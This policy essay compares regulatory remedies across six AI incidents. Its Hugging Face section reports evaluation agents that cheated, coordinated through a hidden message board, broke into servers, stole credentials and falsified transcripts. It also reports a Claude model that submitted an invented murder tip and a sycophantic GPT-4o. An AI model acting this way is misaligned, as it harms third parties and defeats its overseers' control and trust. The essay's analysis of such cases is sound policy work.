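A capability cap would not have helped either, because flagging forms that may contain errors is an ordinary capability that insurers and banks use every day. The harm came from using nationality in the score and from how officials treated the people it selected. Officials read the law as requiring full repayment even when a parent had failed to pay only a small part of the childcare costs, and the courts accepted this reading until 2019. Switching the program off would have spared some families it had not yet selected, but the authority also found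 suspects in other ways and would have kept demanding repayment.

### Chatbots and suicide

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that the chatbot validated and encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement by Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing them. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing, the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

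Seven more suits followed the Raine case in November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), they claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously *sycophantic*, or too ready to flatter and agree. A San Francisco court is handling the Raine case together with similar ones. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases in the original request to combine the cases concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48. The judge approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 14 October eight American states also sued OpenAI, and four more individuals filed claims that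 their lawyers expect to be added to the San Francisco proceeding. None of these steps settles whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

GPT-4o's estimated training compute is above the European threshold and below the Californian one, but the European duties began only in August 2025, after Raine had died. They are also designed for large-scale risks, and of the four named in the code of practice, harmful manipulation is the closest to his case.

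It is hard to see which ability a capability cap would have covered, since a good chatbot should be able to talk patiently with an unhappy person. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so a test of short exchanges could easily have missed the problem.

Interrupting the conversation might have helped, though stopping the whole service over it would make no sense. The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm. It also says the company had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Simply cutting off a person in distress could also do harm, so a better design would bring in a human. A rollback can work against sycophancy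 across the whole service. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of its release because the model had become noticeably more flattering.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million, so the figure for children is based on roughly 100 pictures. Sampling error alone could move that figure by about a fifth in either direction, but the scale is not in doubt.

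Grok's language model was almost certainly above both compute thresholds. But xAI has not said how much compute it used to train its image generator, and far smaller programs could produce fake nudes years earlier. A threshold would have covered xAI because it also trains very large models, but not a small company offering the same function.

A capability cap fits this case better than any of the others. People can define the harmful output precisely and knew about it in advance, and testers can check for it in an afternoon with photographs of consenting adults. Testing for sexual images of children is harder because making them is a crime in many countries, even for a tester. The cap would have to be conditional, because any capable image generator can draw a naked body, and a developer can only add filters that block nude images of real people.

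A shutdown would have worked too. X restricted image generation in replies to paying subscribers on 9 January, and some days later blocked everyone from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok altogether. Assuming the images were made at a steady rate, disabling the function on the fourth day would have prevented about 2.2 million of the 3 million, though those already made would have stayed in circulation.

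### The strike on a school in Minab

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven, a system built by the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Press accounts citing American officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

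The role of AI is disputed. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had in that strike.

If Claude was involved, the model was very probably above the EU AI Act's compute threshold, but the Act excludes military uses. A cap on weapons that choose their own targets would not have applied if a person approved the strike. A shutdown after the missile hit could only have prevented later errors.

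The campaign's speed suggests a different remedy, a rule limiting strikes to the number that people could properly check. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If a team needed an hour to check each target against recent images, the military would have needed 42 teams working around the clock. The rule would have directly addressed the reported cause, whether the mistake began with software or with an old map.

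### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a package store, a service they were allowed to download software from.

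Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the results. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They acted on the false assumption that a scorer would check their records for cheating, and their actions did not improve their results.

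The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and obtained a limited amount of private data. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
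| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI treats an outage as a security incident, rebuilds the package store and restarts the tests; agents set up a new board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's main systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
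| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents attacked Hugging Face |

The entry for 27 June comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If OpenAI had kept the tests off in early July until it understood the message board, the break-in would almost certainly not have happened that month. The staff who handled the outage had the power to stop the tests, but their leaders did not know what the other team had seen in May.

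OpenAI also had programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. It says the programs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alerts are false. At the attack's average rate of about 160 actions an hour, 30 minutes still allows about 80 actions, but it is much better than several days. The records also need protection, since METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

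The model was very probably above both compute thresholds. A cap on releasing models with dangerous hacking abilities would have come too late, because the harm happened during the kind of test a company would use to find out whether its model exceeded the cap. To prevent the harm, a rule would have had to require the developer to strongly isolate the model before the test, based on what the developer expected it to be able to do.

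### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, while OpenAI was still unaware of its agents' attack, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later.

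Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists this among several kinds of unintended action with minimal real-world effects. That is fair for this tip, but a more convincing one could have wasted days of detectives' time or brought suspicion on an innocent person.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model places it in the company's small, fast class. The model's training compute is not public, so it may be above or below the European threshold. No sensible capability cap would forbid filling in a web form, and an emergency shutdown could not have come in time to stop a single submission that nobody noticed.

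The cause was a gap in the instructions. They prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report. Blocking submissions at the network level would have prevented the tip regardless of what the model did. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring works.

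### Where the danger came from

The Dutch program was weak and the Philadelphia model was modest, but both did harm, or could have, because of where people used them. A threshold high enough to exempt universities will never cover a system as weak as the Dutch program. In Minab, too, the reported failures involve old information and hurried checking, which would be dangerous with any software.

The other three cases are harder to assign to one side of the dispute over present and future harm. GPT-4o was one of the most capable models in the world when OpenAI released it in 2024, and within a year teenagers were using it for homework. The Grok case combined a frontier developer's resources with a form of abuse that is years old. The Hugging Face attack was a present harm with a named victim, but it also had several features that people worried about loss of control had long predicted, such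 as agents that coordinate without permission and tamper with records of their own conduct.

The attack supports concerns about loss of control, though less strongly than it may appear to. OpenAI ran the model with fewer safeguards than its products have, and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. Some agents also refused to take part. But hundreds joined an attack that some of them recognised as unauthorised, and a company with fewer resources or less caution could run a similar model with no safeguards.

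### What incident records leave out

These six cases are unusually well documented. Incident records depend on someone noticing a harm, connecting it with an AI system and making it public. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that when Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, OpenAI wrote to ask whether it had been affected. If the company running the agents did not recognise their work, outsiders must often fail to connect a harm with the AI system that caused it.

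A developer can overlook incidents in its own records, as Anthropic did. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had entered other organisations' computers during tests. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Few organisations keep such records or have the means to search them.

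The cause of an incident may remain unclear even when the incident itself is known. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. METR's own inquiry at OpenAI covered a limited period, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account. METR says the text notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

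Diffuse harm barely appears in incident records. If a hiring tool lowered one group's hiring rate from 10% to 9% and a million people from that group applied, 10,000 of them would miss out on work. Each would receive an ordinary rejection, so nobody would have an incident to report. The harm would be visible only in statistics on all the applicants.

Records can also mislead in the other direction. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. Some of them would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect or helped on average, so a list of deaths cannot show how many the chatbot caused or prevented. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare ChatGPT users with similar people who do not use it.

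The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence about its probability. Suppose the risk of an AI takeover had been 10% in each of the four years since ChatGPT's release. The chance of getting through all four without one would still have been 0.9^4, or about 66%. Models in 2023 were so weak that the actual risk that year must have been far lower than 10%, which makes the lack of a takeover so far even less informative about the risk in 2027.

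### Rules on how people use AI

Addressing several of these harms requires rules on how a system is used, whatever its size. The EU's AI Act prohibits some practices, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, exploiting the vulnerabilities of children, and inferring employees' emotions at work. It allows *high-risk* uses, which include hiring, policing and decisions on public benefits, only if the provider manages risks, checks its data for bias, keeps records and makes human oversight possible.

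The high-risk rules were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The same amendments added a ban prompted largely by Grok.

| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
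| High-risk uses such as hiring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems that public authorities already had in use | 2 August 2030 |

The Dutch program would count as high-risk, since the Act lists systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. An honest check of the data would have exposed the use of nationality. But discrimination by nationality was already unlawful, and it continued for years because nobody outside the tax authority looked closely at the score. The new rules will help only if a regulator reads the documents they require. If the Dutch authority still used such a program, it might not have to comply until 2030.

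A list of uses also works poorly for a general-purpose chatbot, which has no single use. Many people use ChatGPT as a counsellor, though OpenAI did not sell it as one. Since January 2026, SB 243, California's narrower law on companion chatbots, has required operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and has let injured users sue. Lawyers can still argue about whether a general assistant counts as a companion chatbot.

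### Making companies pay for harm

Liability has an advantage over all these rules because it does not require a legislature to foresee the harm. The Raines are suing for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a manufacturer responsible for a defective product even if it was careful. Bloomberg Law noted that a judge let most of the claims proceed in an earlier case against another chatbot company, Character.AI. Europe has also made such claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and lets a court presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

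Even so, a company that expects to escape most claims will do too little to prevent harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and would prevent $10 million of harm. If victims could prove their case only 20% of the time, the company would expect to pay $2 million in damages and save money by leaving the safeguard out. Proof is especially hard when a person's own decisions come between the product and the harm. The same problem arises in the 30 complaints over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

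The reason liability fails against diffuse harm is simpler. The rejected job applicants do not know that they have a claim. For the largest harms, liability is limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A company worth $500 billion would lose no more in a $5 trillion disaster than in a $500 billion one, and nobody can sue if a catastrophe leaves no working courts.

### Regulators with their own sector

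Sector regulators can act without waiting for a victim to sue, and they know the sector. The Dutch data protection authority examined the benefits program and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021, more than eight years after the program started. By then the government had promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, so the fine equaled the minimum compensation for about 92 parents.

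In January 2026 Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X over the Grok images, and the European Commission opened one under its law on online platforms. Both could act quickly because people had shared the images on X, which the regulators already supervised. Ofcom pointed out that the British law did not cover every chatbot. The law might not have applied to someone who made the same pictures privately with a standalone program.

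A civilian regulator has no authority over a military strike, so for Minab any remedy has to come from legislators, the armed forces' own investigators or the laws of war. In Philadelphia the police could complain, but the offence of knowingly making a false report fits poorly when no person wrote the tip or knew it existed.

### Models that never leave the laboratory

All these use-based rules are weakest for a model that only its developer uses. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but that means a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI meant its agents to stay in isolation. A recital in the Act also suggests that a model used purely for internal processes is exempt from the duties for general-purpose models if it is not essential to a product and does not affect people's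 rights. Lawyers could argue that the model's escape did affect other people's rights, but only after the harm had occurred.

Liability can cover a developer's internal testing once someone outside the company is hurt. Iowa's suit of 14 October includes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix. California sued in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. But if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, no outsider would have had a claim. Nor would an outsider have a claim over a model that quietly helps its developer build a more dangerous successor.

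In this situation a compute threshold has an advantage over rules on use, because it can apply as soon as training begins. California's SB 53 already does this to some extent by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.
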